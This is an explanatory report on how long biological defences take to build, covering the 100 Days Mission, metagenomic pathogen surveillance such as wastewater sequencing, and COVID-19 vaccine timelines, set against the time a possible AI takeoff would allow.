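# How Long Biological Defences Take to Build: The 100 Days Mission and the Time an AI Takeoff Would Allow

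## What the 100 Days Mission promises

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. It grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, and much of the case for it rests on comparing when the first vaccine arrived with when a 100-day vaccine would have. Scientists in China released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. A vaccine ready 100 days later would have arrived in April, when the world had recorded just over 2 million cases. The first vaccine authorised by a strict regulator arrived in December, when the count was almost 70 million. *What will it take?* (2022), a press release from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), makes this comparison. CEPI is a partnership of governments, companies and charities that funds the development of vaccines against epidemic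 diseases.

The April figure agrees with the World Health Organization's (WHO's) *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020), which gives 2,314,621 confirmed cases for 20 April, 100 days after the sequence release of 11 January. The December figure is a little high. Britain's regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Three days earlier, the total in WHO's *Weekly epidemiological update* (2020) was 61.8 million and growing by about 4 million a week, so it would have been between 63 and 64 million on the day of authorisation. The total reached 70 million around 13 December, judging by WHO's *COVID-19 Weekly Epidemiological Update* (2020).

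Scarce testing distorts the comparison more than the rounding does. Many people who caught the virus in the spring of 2020 were never tested, so recorded cases probably overstate how much the pandemic grew afterwards. Deaths, a steadier measure, rose about ninefold, from 157,847 on 20 April to 1.4 million at the end of November, while recorded cases rose about twenty-sevenfold. Even measured by deaths, most of the harm came after 20 April.

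Researchers at Imperial College London used a model to estimate that vaccines available within 100 days of the release of the viral sequence would have averted 8.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* features this result prominently. There is reason for some caution because CEPI commissioned the work and campaigns for the mission. The estimate also depends on people receiving doses, which the mission's target does not include.

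### Origins and oversight

CEPI was launched at Davos in 2017. *The 100 Days Mission* (Gouglas, Christodoulou and Hatchett, 2023), written by three CEPI staff, credits CEPI with first setting the 100-day goal and the British government with naming it. In February 2021 Britain's prime minister asked the G7 group of large rich democracies to look for ways to shorten the time from discovery to deployment. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership, an independent group of scientists, officials and industry figures, responded in June with the mission's founding document, *100 Days Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021). CEPI's target had covered only vaccines, but the partnership added tests and treatments and made 25 recommendations for reaching all three targets.

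G7 leaders welcomed the mission at their summit in Carbis Bay that month, and the G20 and the US government endorsed it later, but none of this is binding. To keep governments and companies working toward the mission, the G7's scientific advisers called for a small body to track progress, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS). Its steering group meets quarterly and includes governments from recent and coming G7 and G20 presidencies, WHO, the Wellcome and Gates foundations, and the drug industry's international federation. A separate panel of scientists and executives checks the secretariat's annual report.

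The secretariat's main instruments are that report and a scorecard, which it has produced since 2023 with the research group Impact Global Health. For each of a set of priority viruses, the scorecard tracks research funding, approved products and how many candidates have reached human trials. IPPS's latest *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". The secretariat is temporary, with a mandate that ends in March 2027, and in January 2026 it was still looking for a long-term host for the scorecard. In May it held a discussion at the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, about how the mission will continue after March 2027.

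### What "ready" means

The partnership set three goals for day 100:

- accurate, approved rapid tests that work at the point of care;
- an initial regimen of treatments;
- vaccines ready for production at scale and global deployment.

The response to COVID-19 missed all of these targets. The partnership counted days from 30 January 2020, when WHO declared an international emergency. By that count, WHO approved the first rapid test on day 236, although automated laboratory tests were available by day 64. The first treatment shown to save lives, the cheap steroid dexamethasone, came on day 138, and the first vaccine came on day 307. Treatment came closest to its target because dexamethasone was already an established drug, so researchers only had to show that it worked against a new disease.

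CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) gives the fullest wording of the goal for vaccines: by day 100 they should be "ready for initial authorisation and manufacturing at scale". Initial authorisation here means emergency authorisation, a regulator's permission to use a product in an emergency before full approval. CEPI expects it to cover the people at highest risk first. Manufacturing at scale means that factories can begin making the vaccine in bulk. The goal does not include stockpiling billions of doses or vaccinating the world by day 100. CEPI treats wider roll-out as a later stage and points to a proposal from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, for a "second 100 days" to produce and distribute enough doses.

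IPPS's 2026 report describes the goal in one passage as vaccines prepared for production at scale, and in another as vaccines ready for large-scale deployment. Only the second requires doses that already exist. A country could meet the first description on day 100 with a factory ready to start production and almost nobody vaccinated.

CEPI also attached the words "when appropriate" to its goal. Authorising a vaccine this quickly means accepting less evidence about how well it works, and CEPI wants to do so only where the threat justifies it and safeguards are in place. The partnership added that some pathogens will need many years of work before 100 days is feasible.

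### When the clock starts

The meaning of "100 days" depends on day zero, the event that starts the count, and sources on the mission use at least three. CEPI's original target counted from the sequencing of the pathogen, and its comparison of April with December 2020 still does. Its 2022 report uses the recognition of a pandemic pathogen. The partnership chose the day WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, its formal alarm for outbreaks that threaten several countries.

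For COVID-19, the sequence was released 19 days before the declaration. The vaccine was authorised 326 days after the sequence release and 307 days after the declaration. Day 100 falls on 20 April if counted from the release and 9 May if counted from the declaration. By 8 May, WHO (2020) had counted 3,759,967 cases, 62 per cent more than on 20 April, so a team that met the target exactly could face a larger pandemic if the count started at the declaration.

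How much larger depends on the doubling time, the time infections take to double. Over *t* days, an epidemic with a doubling time of *T* days multiplies by 2^(*t*/*T*). Between 20 April and 8 May 2020, with lockdowns in force across much of the world, the recorded total was doubling about every 26 days, so a 19-day difference did limited damage. In an unchecked epidemic with a doubling time of five days, the same 19 days would multiply infections about fourteenfold. A full 100 days would allow twenty doublings, a factor of about a million, if enough people remained to infect. Even a perfectly executed 100-day response is slow against such an epidemic unless other measures hold it back in the meantime.

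Counting from the release of the sequence is a fair test of vaccine designers' speed, because they can begin work once they have it, but it leaves out any time the virus spent circulating before anyone sequenced it. Counting from recognition of the threat is closer to what the public cares about, but people seldom agree afterwards on when that happened. The declaration has a definite date, and governments can tie money and emergency procedures to it in advance. But it comes from a committee process that can run late, and a late declaration makes the response look faster than it was.

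The time between the first reports to WHO and the declaration of an emergency can vary widely, as two Ebola epidemics show. It was 138 days in the West African epidemic that began in 2014. In the 2026 epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine, it was 12 days, according to Lurie and Kelland's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*. A vaccine ready 100 days after the declaration would have met the mission's target in either epidemic, but it would have come 238 days after the first reports in the earlier one and 112 days after them in the later one.

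In practice the secretariat counts from the declaration. IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026) starts the Bundibugyo clock on 17 May, and IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) puts day 100 on 25 August. The clock leaves out what IPPS calls a four-week detection gap before 17 May. Choosing day zero may become even harder because amended international health regulations now provide for a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", which would normally come later than an ordinary declaration and so adds another possible starting date.

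### Response time, build time and lead time

All of these clocks measure response time, which is the number of days from recognising an outbreak to having a given defence in use, with the capacity that already exists. The mission's target ends at authorisation and readiness to manufacture, so part of the response remains after the target is met. Build time is the months or years it takes to create the capacity for a response. Lead time is how far ahead of needing a defence people must start work on it. For a defence that people make after an alarm, lead time is build time plus response time.

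Consider a hypothetical vaccine plant that takes three years to build, equip and staff, and that, once running, can have a new vaccine in use 100 days after an alarm. Its response time is 100 days, its build time is three years, and its lead time is the sum of the two. The 100-day figure applies only to a country that already has the plant when the alarm comes. A government that orders the plant that day will wait the full three years and 100 days for the vaccine.

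Aurélia Nguyen, CEPI's deputy chief executive, makes the same point in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*. She told Kelland that the mission starts long before an emergency, with years of research, vaccine design, manufacturing preparation and regulatory work. She thought new Bundibugyo vaccines were unlikely to be ready in 100 days, mainly because they lacked this head start.

Much of that early work goes into vaccine platforms, which are reusable ways of making vaccines in which mainly the pathogen-specific part changes. With messenger RNA, for example, developers swap in a new genetic instruction but keep the same manufacturing process and many of the same quality tests. A platform takes years to develop, but most of that development needs to happen only once, so each new vaccine starts from a process that manufacturers and regulators already know.

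Speeding up a step shortens the response only if that step is on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the shortest possible total time. Suppose a clinical trial takes 60 days and factory preparation, running alongside it, takes 40. Halving the factory work to 20 days saves no time, because the trial still takes 60. Cutting the trial to 45 days saves 15 days, but cutting it to 30 saves only 20, because the factory work still takes 40. A tool that makes one stage of vaccine development ten times faster may therefore shorten the whole response only slightly, or not at all.

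Some defences need little or no response. Ventilation that removes germs from a school's air works before anyone notices an outbreak, and a hospital with a store of good masks can hand them out the same day. Biological hardening means putting such defences in place before an outbreak so that it does less harm. Almost all of its lead time is build time, so the work has to start before any alarm, but the defences don't depend on someone raising the alarm promptly.

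### Where an AI takeoff comes in

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it would last months or many years. IPPS expects AI to speed up the design of vaccines and treatments and to improve surveillance, but warns that it could also add to biological risks. A short takeoff could therefore bring new dangers before institutions had finished building their defences, though it could also give them far more research ability.

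People can wait until takeoff begins to start building a defence only if its lead time is shorter than the takeoff. If the vaccine from the imaginary plant had to be in use by the end of a six-month takeoff, a lead time of about 39 months would mean starting work on the plant 33 months before the takeoff began. If AI cut the build time from three years to one, the lead time would fall to about 15 months, and work would still have to begin nine months before the takeoff. A government could wait for the takeoff to start only if the build time fell to less than three months, and even then the alarm would have to come as soon as the plant was ready.

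## Noticing a new outbreak early

Any defence that people build in response to an outbreak has to wait until someone notices the outbreak, which took about four weeks in the 2026 Bundibugyo epidemic. Warnings can come from clinicians who see unusual cases, from laboratories that test for particular pathogens, and from metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without anyone having to choose a target pathogen in advance.

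### Clinicians, targeted tests and sequencing

A clinician can raise an alarm without special equipment after noticing several patients with the same unexplained illness. Health authorities also look for patterns too spread out for any one doctor to see. In syndromic surveillance, which IFP, a think tank, traces back more than twenty years, emergency departments electronically report their patients' main complaints. This costs little because the patients come anyway, and it doesn't require identifying the pathogen. But it works only once people are ill enough to seek care, and a new disease with ordinary symptoms can be mistaken for flu. If patients reach hospital ten days after infection, an epidemic that doubles every five days quadruples in that time.

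Targeted tests look for the genetic material of pathogens on a list, usually with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. They are sensitive and can be very fast. bioMérieux's *WATCHFIRE Solution now available for wastewater monitoring in the United States* (2026) advertises panels that screen wastewater on site for more than 40 pathogens in about an hour. The testing company Biobot offers results in as little as three to five days for samples sent to a central laboratory. Neither service can find a pathogen that is not on its list, so targeted tests are most useful once someone has identified the threat.

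Metagenomic sequencing can pick up a pathogen that nobody was looking for, including in people who feel well, but it costs more than PCR and takes longer. How much warning it adds depends on the disease. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modelled three metagenomic sequencing systems for a deployed military population. One sequenced environmental samples continuously, one began sequencing after a signal from wearable sensors, and one began after patients showed symptoms. Against a virus like the original COVID-19 strain, environmental sampling gave the earliest detection, followed by wearables. Both had a smaller advantage over the symptom-based system for diseases that spread very fast or make most infected people visibly ill.

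### From sample to alarm

The largest American effort of this kind is CASPER, a network of university laboratories and SecureBio, a nonprofit whose detection team was formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory. CASPER's partners collect wastewater each week, mostly at treatment plants, where one sample can cover a whole city. Many wastewater studies collect each sample over 24 hours so that it doesn't depend on who used a toilet at a particular moment.

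Laboratory staff then filter out much of the bacteria, extract the remaining genetic material and prepare it for a sequencing machine. The machine produces "reads", each a short stretch of genetic code from one fragment. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that CASPER typically generates about a billion read pairs per sample. A read pair covers the two ends of one fragment and counts as one read in the arithmetic below. According to Grimm's proposal for a US national system, *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, getting from sample to data with the right equipment should take under 48 hours for wastewater and under 24 hours for nasal swabs.

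Next, software compares the reads with databases of known organisms and flags any that match a pathogen of concern or look unusual. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) sets a target of under an hour for this whole analysis. Experts then judge whether each flagged read is real. SecureBio (2026) reports that this review threatened to overwhelm the staff as the volume of data grew, so they gave the clear-cut cases to AI models, reducing the human workload by about 80 per cent.

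CASPER's fastest run from sample to notification took seven days. Its partners collected a sample on 9 March 2026, found measles in it, and told a local health department on 16 March. If Grimm's 48 hours is realistic for wastewater, most of the week went on transport, waiting for a machine, analysis and review. SecureBio sees a way to cut the total to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment.

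After notification, a laboratory may need to confirm the finding with a separate test, and officials have to decide what to do. Neither step has a standard duration. In one false alarm in 2025, it took several days just to establish what the signal was.

### How many people are infected when the alarm comes

If a laboratory sequences *n* reads and a virus accounts for a share *s* of them, then on average:

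expected matching reads = *n* × *s*

Only a tiny share of the sequencing reads from sewage come from the virus, because most of the genetic material comes from bacteria. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for pathogen early detection*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) standardised this measure as *r*, the share of reads that come from a virus in a week when 1 per cent of the population catches it. For the COVID-19 virus in one set of Californian samples, *r* was about one read in 10 million, according to *Sequencing Swabs*, a post explaining the measure. While infections are rare, the share rises in proportion to them, so in a week when 0.1 per cent of people catch the virus, it is a tenth of *r*.

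Now suppose the laboratory sequences *n* reads every week and keeps a running total of matches. The total depends on *C*, the fraction of the population infected so far:

expected matches so far = *n* × *r* × *C* / 0.01

The alarm goes off when this total reaches some threshold, *k*. Solving for *C* gives the fraction of people infected by then:

*C* = 0.01 × *k* / (*n* × *r*)

With a billion reads a week, an *r* of one in 10 million and a threshold of 100 reads, *C* comes to 1 per cent, so 10,000 people in a city of a million would already have caught the virus. The right threshold depends on how recognisable the virus is. A handful of reads may be enough for a pathogen already in the databases, while an unfamiliar one may take far more. With a threshold of 10 reads, the alarm would come once 0.1 per cent of people had been infected, and with a threshold of 1,000, it would come at 10 per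 cent.

The least certain number is *r*. A later version of the analysis, *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues), used three American studies to estimate *r* for the COVID-19 virus at 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, a more than 600-fold range. It attributes much of the variation to differences in sewer systems and laboratory methods. The table applies the formula to both ends of that range and to the Californian figure, with a threshold of 100 reads.

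| Reads per week | Infected at alarm, *r* = 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Infected at alarm, *r* = 10⁻⁷ | Infected at alarm, *r* = 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.4% | 1% | No alarm |
| 10 billion | 0.04% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 100 billion | 0.004% | 0.01% | 2.6% |

In the top right cell, the laboratory would expect only 38 matching reads even after everyone in the city had caught the virus.

More sequencing can make up for a low share, but only at great expense. By 2025 the price of sequencing had fallen below $1,000 per billion read pairs, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory. At that price, a billion reads a week costs about $50,000 a year for each site. To raise the alarm at the same 1 per cent, a laboratory with the lowest share would need about 263 billion reads a week, at nearly $14 million a year. Better sample preparation can therefore be worth far more than extra sequencing. The amount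 of sequencing needed also depends on the virus. For one that sheds like influenza A, the observatory estimated that it would typically take three runs a week on the largest setting of a top-end machine to flag the virus before about 2 per cent of people had caught it.

Laboratories can also raise the share with capture panels, sets of molecular probes that pull listed viruses out of the sample before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues found that a panel cut yearly costs 24- to 29-fold for a system meant to catch a COVID-like virus before 0.01 per cent of people had been infected. The saving applies to viruses on the panel, and the method may become less sensitive to unexpected ones, which are the main reason for using metagenomics.

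### Why doubling time still matters

The formula does not include the doubling time, so fast and slow epidemics reach the threshold at the same fraction infected. But a fast epidemic gets there much sooner and grows more while the laboratory is working.

In the same city of a million, going from one infection to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, which is 40 days if infections double every three days and 133 days if they double every ten. Ten times as much sequencing would move the detection threshold 3.3 doublings earlier, which is about 33 days for the slower epidemic but only ten for the faster one.

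Laboratory delay, by contrast, matters more in a fast epidemic than in a slow one. During a seven-day turnaround, the slow epidemic grows 1.6-fold and the fast one fivefold, so the share of people infected in the fast epidemic rises from 1 per cent when the decisive sample is taken to about 5 per cent when the result is reported. Cutting the turnaround from seven days to three would help as much as sequencing 2.5 times more deeply in the fast epidemic, but only 1.3 times more deeply in the slow one. Weekly sampling adds up to seven more days of delay.

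### Swabs and travellers

Nasal and throat swabs contain far less bacterial material than sewage. SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* estimates that, for a COVID-like virus, pooling swabs from people in public places would be 10 to 100 times more sensitive than sampling wastewater. In *Sequencing Swabs*, a pool of 200 swabs gives a typical *r* of 4 × 10⁻⁵, about 400 times the wastewater figure. If 1 per cent of people had caught the virus that week, 100 of every 2.5 million sequencing reads would then match it.

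The number of people swabbed then becomes the limit. If one person in a thousand is carrying the virus, a random pool of 200 has only about an 18 per cent chance of including a carrier, and more sequencing doesn't help if the pool has none. Each extra swab also takes staff time, whereas a wastewater sample costs about the same however many people contribute to it. SecureBio's Boston programme, which sends samplers out on most days, had collected just over 16,000 swabs by March 2026.

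Travellers are worth sampling because they can carry a new pathogen between continents within a day. Aircraft wastewater also has an advantage over city sewage, since human viruses made up a much larger fraction of its sequencing reads in early tests. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, connects this advantage to earlier findings that detection can depend less on whom you sample than on how much other microbes obscure the virus.

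Air sampling in terminals is another option, but results so far are mixed. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that influenza levels in the air closely followed national clinical data. The COVID-19 virus was found in 98 per cent of air samples, and its levels did not significantly match those in the other sources.

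### What the pilots have found

*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) reports CASPER's main results, which cover 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people, or about 4 per cent of Americans. Between December 2023 and December 2025, the network's readings for COVID-19, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus rose and fell with PCR and clinical data. The network also detected H5N1 bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle, as well as West Nile virus and measles.

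The best evidence of early warning comes from measles. Lungfish (2026), a team that shares its sequencing data with health departments, found the virus in wastewater from two states before the authorities there had received any case reports. CASPER had made 21 measles detections by March 2026, the first from a single case in a catchment of more than a million people. That is much better than the formula's 1 per cent, partly because a few reads are enough to recognise a virus as familiar as measles. But SecureBio points out that judging the system's sensitivity to measles also requires counting the cases it missed.

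During the 2026 football World Cup, Biobot and Baylor College of Medicine monitored areas with about 14 million people, using a capture panel for more than 3,000 viruses. Matus and Harrison (2026) report in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* that the programme sequenced 579 samples over ten weeks and found 133 viral species relevant to human health. It detected measles in places with and without reported cases and found no Ebola or Marburg virus. The team told its partners about worrying detections in under 12 hours on average. That time appears to be counted from the detection, so it can't be compared with CASPER's seven days.

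These were all known viruses. New ones are harder to find, and the tools for finding them are less mature. One approach is to look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, without relying on databases of known sequences. When the Nucleic Acid Observatory tried this on 84 billion read pairs from one city, it found growing sequences and organisms, but there were too many short growing sequences for the next stage of the analysis to handle.

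### Adding sites and building a network

Adding a site to a working network requires a treatment plant that agrees to take part, regular shipping and more sequencing. It can take months instead of years because the laboratory, software and trained staff already exist. In 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory planned a large expansion of its sequencing over a few months, with a $3 million grant to cover a year. The World Cup programme ran for ten weeks, but it relied on a method that Baylor had been refining for more than six years.

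A national system takes longer. Grimm estimates that the United States could build one in two to three years for up to $100 million a year, with another programme of two to four years, partly overlapping, to develop the analysis. The proposal gives most of the money to three streams:

- $44 million for nasal swabs at 20 airports, which should detect a new respiratory pathogen before it has infected 0.015 per cent of air travellers;
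- $10 million for aircraft wastewater at six airports, with detection before 0.04 per cent;
- $26 million for sequencing respiratory samples from patients who tested negative for known pathogens.

The sensitivity figures come from simulations, and the timetable assumes that much of the infrastructure already exists. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collects samples from thousands of travellers a week, and its National Wastewater Surveillance System covers more than 100 million people. But these programmes mostly run tests for specific pathogens. CBS News also reports that the airport wastewater programme operates at only four of an estimated 333 airports that receive international passengers.

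Approval and funding can take as long as the technical work. The president's 2026 budget proposed a "Biothreat Radar" that would return metagenomic results within 24 hours. The CDC's 2027 budget request still lists it as something to develop and deploy, including at ports of entry. According to R&D World, a House committee has approved money for it, but the final sum depends on negotiations with the Senate.

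Existing capacity could shrink, and a network that loses its staff takes time to rebuild. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reports that money for the national wastewater system will run out unless Congress provides more. ADLM, a laboratory medicine association, puts the budget of CDC's pathogen-sequencing programme at $43 million, compared with a CDC estimate that it needs up to $175 million.

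Britain is also at an early stage. The UK Health Security Agency is exploring the use of wastewater to give early warning of pathogens such as mpox, West Nile virus and Lassa virus, according to Healthcare Management's *Wastewater monitoring techniques could catch pandemic threats early*. The agency also has a metagenomics programme called mSCAPE.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of what a global network would cost. *National investment case development for pathogen genomics* (2025) found no standard method for working out the costs and benefits of even a national system covering several pathogens. As a rough minimum, a thousand sites each sequencing a billion reads a week at the American price would spend about $52 million a year on sequencing, before paying for laboratories, transport or staff. *Unveiling the global urban virome through wastewater metagenomics* showed that wide sampling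 is possible, using samples collected from 62 cities on six continents between 2017 and 2019. An early-warning network would have to turn such samples into results within days, every week. Countries without sequencing laboratories would probably need longer than Grimm's two to three years.

### How early warning fails

The simplest way a monitoring network fails is when an outbreak starts among people it doesn't sample. The outbreak then has to spread into a monitored area before the network can begin to measure it. A first warning from a hospital or another country is a sign of this failure. Many places have no sewers or treatment plants to sample, though health workers can sometimes use other sources. APHL's *From surveillance to action* describes a mass gathering in Uganda in 2025 where they collected 44 samples in four days from wastewater, surface water and communal sources.

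False alarms become a bigger problem as a network grows. A thousand sites sampling weekly would produce 52,000 samples a year. If one in 10,000 set off a serious false alarm, officials would face about five a year. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a false alarm from 2025. A contractor found fragments of the COVID-19 virus alongside apparently synthetic genetic material in American wastewater and could not rule out something malicious. The contractor's report reached health leaders just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and did not explain how the sample had been collected. It took several days and urgent calls to experts to establish that the material had contaminated the sample during sequencing.

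A signal can also be real without meaning that anyone is infected. In 2024 wastewater testing detected H5 bird flu at several American sites, and health departments put considerable effort into looking for human cases before tracing the virus to milk-processing plants and farm vehicles. The World Cup programme found rubella at a single site, at a steady level that did not look like an outbreak, and the sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. The most likely source was a nearby research facility. Matus and Harrison could not settle this the way they wanted because there was no validated rubella test for wastewater. The lack of a validated test could often slow confirmation of a new pathogen, since nobody will have one on the day of the first alarm.

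Even a confirmed alarm is useful only if officials act on it. The Center for Health Security found no standard rules for deciding how worrying a metagenomic result is or how to respond. Health departments in the World Cup programme wanted to know how far to trust a result at low concentration and what to tell the public. BioWatch, an expensive American programme to detect biological attacks, has run for more than two decades, yet critics still fault it for lacking agreed response procedures and for false positives, which lost it the trust of local officials.

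American food-safety officials did better when they introduced whole-genome sequencing to trace outbreaks of foodborne disease. They phased it in with standard methods, shared data and trained staff in state and local laboratories, so the rules for acting on results developed alongside the ability to produce them. The centre credits this approach with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses and saving $500 million a year.

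## Making and authorising a vaccine: from 326 days to 100

The COVID-19 vaccine developed by the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech was the first to be authorised by a strict regulator, 326 days after the virus's sequence was released on 11 January 2020. According to CEPI, the earliest COVID-19 vaccines took between a tenth and a fifth as long as four older vaccines used for comparison. Reaching 100 days would mean cutting the time by another two-thirds. Most of the 326 days were spent testing the vaccine rather than making it.

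### Where the 326 days went

Pfizer and BioNTech gave their first human dose 103 days after the sequence release and began their late-stage trial on day 198. They had the first evidence that the vaccine worked on day 302, and Britain authorised it on day 326.

| Stage | Days since sequence release | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Design, animal tests and first doses for trials | 0–103 | 103 days |
| Early trials of safety, dose and immune response | 103–198 | 95 days |
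| Late-stage trial, up to the first efficacy result | 198–302 | 104 days |
| Further data, filing and review | 302–326 | 24 days |

Even if BioNTech had made the vaccine instantly, testing and review at this pace would have taken 223 days. The company also lost a little time at the start. Zimmer, Thomas and Gelles (2020) reported in the *New York Times* that BioNTech's chief executive, Ugur Sahin, assembled a team of 40 in late January, after reading about the virus in the *Lancet*.

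The American company Moderna was much quicker to produce doses. It settled on a design with government scientists on 13 January and finished its first clinical batch on 7 February, day 27. Staff worked through the weekend to test the roughly 500 vials, but the sterility tests took about two weeks, according to The Wall Street Journal. The batch left the factory on 24 February, day 44. People often quote 42 days because Moderna counted from the day it chose the design. The first volunteer received a dose on day 65, more than five weeks before Pfizer and BioNTech's first volunteer did.

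Moderna then lost its whole lead. Its two separate early trials took 19 weeks, while Pfizer and BioNTech tested several candidates and doses side by side and had chosen one within 13 weeks. Both vaccines entered late-stage trials on 27 July.

Developers saved most of their time by doing steps at the same time that they would normally do in turn. They ran animal studies alongside human trials. Pfizer (2020) was already expanding production in May, when the first American volunteers received their doses. AstraZeneca, which developed its vaccine with Oxford University, began commercial-scale production in early summer. Because of this at-risk manufacturing (making doses before anyone knows whether the vaccine works or will be authorised), preparing factories did not add to the total time. Regulators read data as they came in, and companies cut the idle time between steps from about a year to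 less than three weeks, according to CEPI.

None of this could make volunteers catch the virus sooner. Pfizer and BioNTech had planned to first analyse the results after 32 cases of COVID-19, but BioNTech (2020) reported that they raised the minimum to 62 after talks with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By the time the talks ended, the trial had 94 cases. An independent committee examined them on 8 November and found the vaccine more than 90 per cent effective.

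An earlier look at the efficacy data might not have brought an earlier American authorisation. The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, which the companies did not expect to have until the third week of November. The statistician Witold Więcek argues in the magazine Asterisk that this rule made the planned early looks largely irrelevant. Pfizer announced the final efficacy result on 18 November, according to its *About Our Landmark Trial*. Britain authorised the vaccine two weeks later, and the United States authorised it on 11 December.

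AstraZeneca's experience shows how much a vaccine's timeline depends on where the virus is spreading. The company began a combined middle- and late-stage trial 60 days before Pfizer and BioNTech but received authorisation 28 days after them. Infections were scarce in the northern summer, so it added sites in South Africa and Brazil. It also mistakenly gave a large share of its volunteers a lower dose than planned.

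CEPI's comparison covers ten vaccines. Viral-vector vaccines use a harmless virus to carry a genetic instruction into the body, inactivated vaccines contain killed virus, and protein vaccines contain pieces of the virus. All figures below are days since the sequence release.

| Vaccine | Type | First volunteer | Late-stage trial starts | First authorisation anywhere | Strict regulator or WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
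| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 103 | 198 | 326 | 326 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 65 | 198 | 342 | 342 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 103 | 138 | 354 | 354 |
| Gamaleya (Sputnik V) | Viral vector | 158 | 240 | 213 | 376 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | 193 | 240 | 413 | 413 |
| CanSino | Viral vector | 65 | 248 | 411 | 436 |
| Sinopharm | Inactivated | 92 | 186 | 193 | 482 |
| Sinovac | Inactivated | 96 | 192 | 231 | 507 |
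| Bharat Biotech | Inactivated | 186 | 305 | 357 | 662 |
| Novavax | Protein | 135 | 257 | 660 | 706 |

Sinopharm and Sinovac, which used the old method of killing the virus, began human trials before Pfizer and BioNTech, which used newer mRNA technology. Authorisation could be slow even after a good trial result. Novavax reported efficacy close to its main competitors' in January 2021, but more than ten months passed before a strict regulator or WHO cleared the vaccine.

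### What best practice could save

CEPI and the consultancy McKinsey estimated that a developer combining the best practice from each COVID-19 vaccine could produce a vaccine in about 250 to 300 days, while still completing a late-stage trial before anyone outside the trial received a dose.

| Stage | COVID-19 vaccines | Combined best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Design, animal tests and first doses | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks |
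| Early trials | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks |
| Late-stage trial | 16 weeks on average | 15 weeks |
| Filing and review | 5 weeks on average | 3 weeks |

The right-hand column totals 36 to 40 weeks, or 252 to 280 days. CEPI estimates that enrolling people in the late-stage trial as soon as the early results arrive could save another two to four weeks. The upper end of CEPI's range, 300 days, is only 8 per cent less than 326.

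The late-stage trial barely shrinks because the fastest companies had already used most of the available ways to shorten it. The trial and review together take 18 weeks, or 126 days, so a trial like those of 2020 rules out a 100-day vaccine even if every earlier step takes no time.

These figures are less certain than they look. They assume that developers have experience with a related virus, have a suitable platform and can make enough doses for the trials. CEPI says it based its estimates of time savings mostly on interviews with experts, and half of the 46 interviewees worked for vaccine developers.

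### Thirty days to adapt a prototype

CEPI's 100-day schedule allows about 30 days to prepare a vaccine for human trials, 60 to gather evidence and 10 for the regulator's decision. It starts from a prototype vaccine that developers have already made and tested against one member of a virus family and can adapt to a related virus. CEPI thinks scientists could design the new vaccine in two days if they had a suitable prototype, but building a collection of prototypes takes years.

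Making and checking the doses takes much longer. Moderna finished its batch on day 27, but testing wasn't complete until two weeks after the 30-day target. CEPI's own report allows five weeks for the first mRNA batches and five to seven weeks for platforms in general, both longer than 30 days.

In *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*, a later and even tighter plan, CEPI staff Kim, Sabet-Azad and colleagues (2025) expect manufacturers to release doses for a large trial after six weeks at the earliest. Manufacturers would then take about eight weeks to validate the process, or show that they can make the same vaccine reliably, bringing the total to 98 days. A 60-day trial starting on day 42 would end on day 102, before the regulator had made a decision. To stay within 100 days, developers would need a smaller batch sooner, a shorter trial or a review that was almost complete when the trial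 ended.

Meeting the 100-day target also requires regulators to let human trials begin while studies of toxicity and of where the vaccine travels in the body are still under way. They are more likely to agree if the vaccine's platform already has a good safety record. Manufacturers need raw materials in stock and quicker ways to test for contamination. Laboratories need a test that measures immunity to the new virus, and CEPI thinks developing one could take five weeks under ideal conditions. That work requires blood serum from people who have recovered, and there may be few of them early in an outbreak.

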